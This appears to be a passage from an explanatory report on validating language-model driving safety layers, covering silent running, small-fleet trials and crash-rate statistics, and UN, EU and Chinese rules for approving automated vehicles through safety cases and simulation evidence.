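A comparison with the emergency brake alone would have been useful. On the one-way road, the full system calculated that maximum braking would stop the car in time, and an ordinary automatic brake could have done the same without a language model. The junction is a better argument for the model, because braking alone could not prevent the crash there. The experiment gives a rough estimate of $p_s$ in two situations, but calculating a crash rate for public roads would also require knowing how often those situations occur.

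### Silent running and early deployment

After track tests, developers can try silent running, the logging-only condition described earlier, in ordinary traffic while a person or an approved system drives.

Silent running is a good way to find the harm that the cut-in test missed. Suppose the layer would have braked hard without need 600 times in a million kilometres. If one in 400 of those stops led to a collision from behind, the layer would cause 1.5 extra collisions over that distance, the same increase as in the worked example. The one-in-400 estimate would have to come from elsewhere, because the car never carries out the recorded stops, so silent running can't show how other drivers would react to them.

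Only deployment can test the complete system, so developers can begin with a small fleet, limited speeds and familiar roads. Fifty cars driving 200 km a day would cover a million kilometres in 100 days. If they had no police-reported crashes in that distance, the upper bound on their crash rate would be close to the rate for human drivers.

Even a car that crashed half as often as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of completing this test without a crash. A developer therefore shouldn't treat one crash as proof of failure, and should decide in advance how long the trial will last, as in a simulated test.

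### What the rules require

Regulators have adopted much of this reasoning. The United Nations vehicle forum has produced two closely matched sets of rules for automated driving. One is a global technical regulation, which countries can use as a template for their own laws. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the forum established it on 24 June 2026 with votes from the United States, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and others.

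A United Nations global technical regulation doesn't become law automatically. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each participating country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of such a regulation, and to notify the UN forum if it can't.

The other is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Countries that apply it are bound by it and recognise one another's approvals. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the new framework was expected to take effect in about a month, but the official notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object to this regulation, provisionally numbered 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect around the end of January 2027.

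Both sets of rules centre on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes its parts as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, using simulation, track tests and real-world driving. After the cars go on sale, the manufacturer must monitor them and report significant safety events.

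No collision rate guarantees approval. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft global regulation emphasised the safety case instead of a single performance metric. According to GlobalAutoRegs, both sets of rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The drawback is that the manufacturer writes the safety case and the authority has to judge it. A fixed list of tests would be easier to apply, but companies could tune their cars to pass it, and no list could cover every road.

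Simulation counts as evidence only if the manufacturer can show that it is credible. An amendment presented in June and listed by GlobalAutoRegs requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. For a test in highway-env, the manufacturer would have to state that the model receives exact positions, that the surrounding traffic drives politely, and that the simulation pauses while the model computes.

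The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, already sets detailed requirements for assessing simulations. Under it, assessors consider what a simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its software and data are sound, whether its users have the right skills, and whether it suits the purpose. The regulation as published in 2022 also included an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing that a vehicle meets this limit through test driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, which explains why the regulation lets manufacturers combine several kinds of evidence.

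China's mandatory national standard, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that it covers passenger and goods vehicles at Level 3, where a person must take over when asked, and at Level 4, but not automated parking. Manufacturers must manage safety throughout the product's life and run simulation, field and road tests during development.

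The version that IGARR's *China* (2026) described in March also includes a safety-case assessment and separate conformity tests. *自动驾驶技术的安全性如何？* (2026), from the self-published motoring column 车市新探, adds that the system must match a qualified and attentive human driver, and that companies may not use cars already delivered to customers as test platforms. If that is correct, a company could not wait until after the sale to validate a new driving function.

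A typical paper compares a language-model driver with and without its safety layer, whereas the UN rules compare the whole system with a good human driver. A safety case for SANDRA might claim that the car will not run into the vehicle ahead on a motorway, because it carries out only actions that leave it a safe way to stop. Lin and colleagues supply the logic of that argument and a demonstration in simulated traffic. An assessor would also need to know how often the sensors miss a vehicle, how well the brakes work on a wet road, how often other drivers exceed the assumed limits, and whether the verified fail-safe plan is always ready in time.
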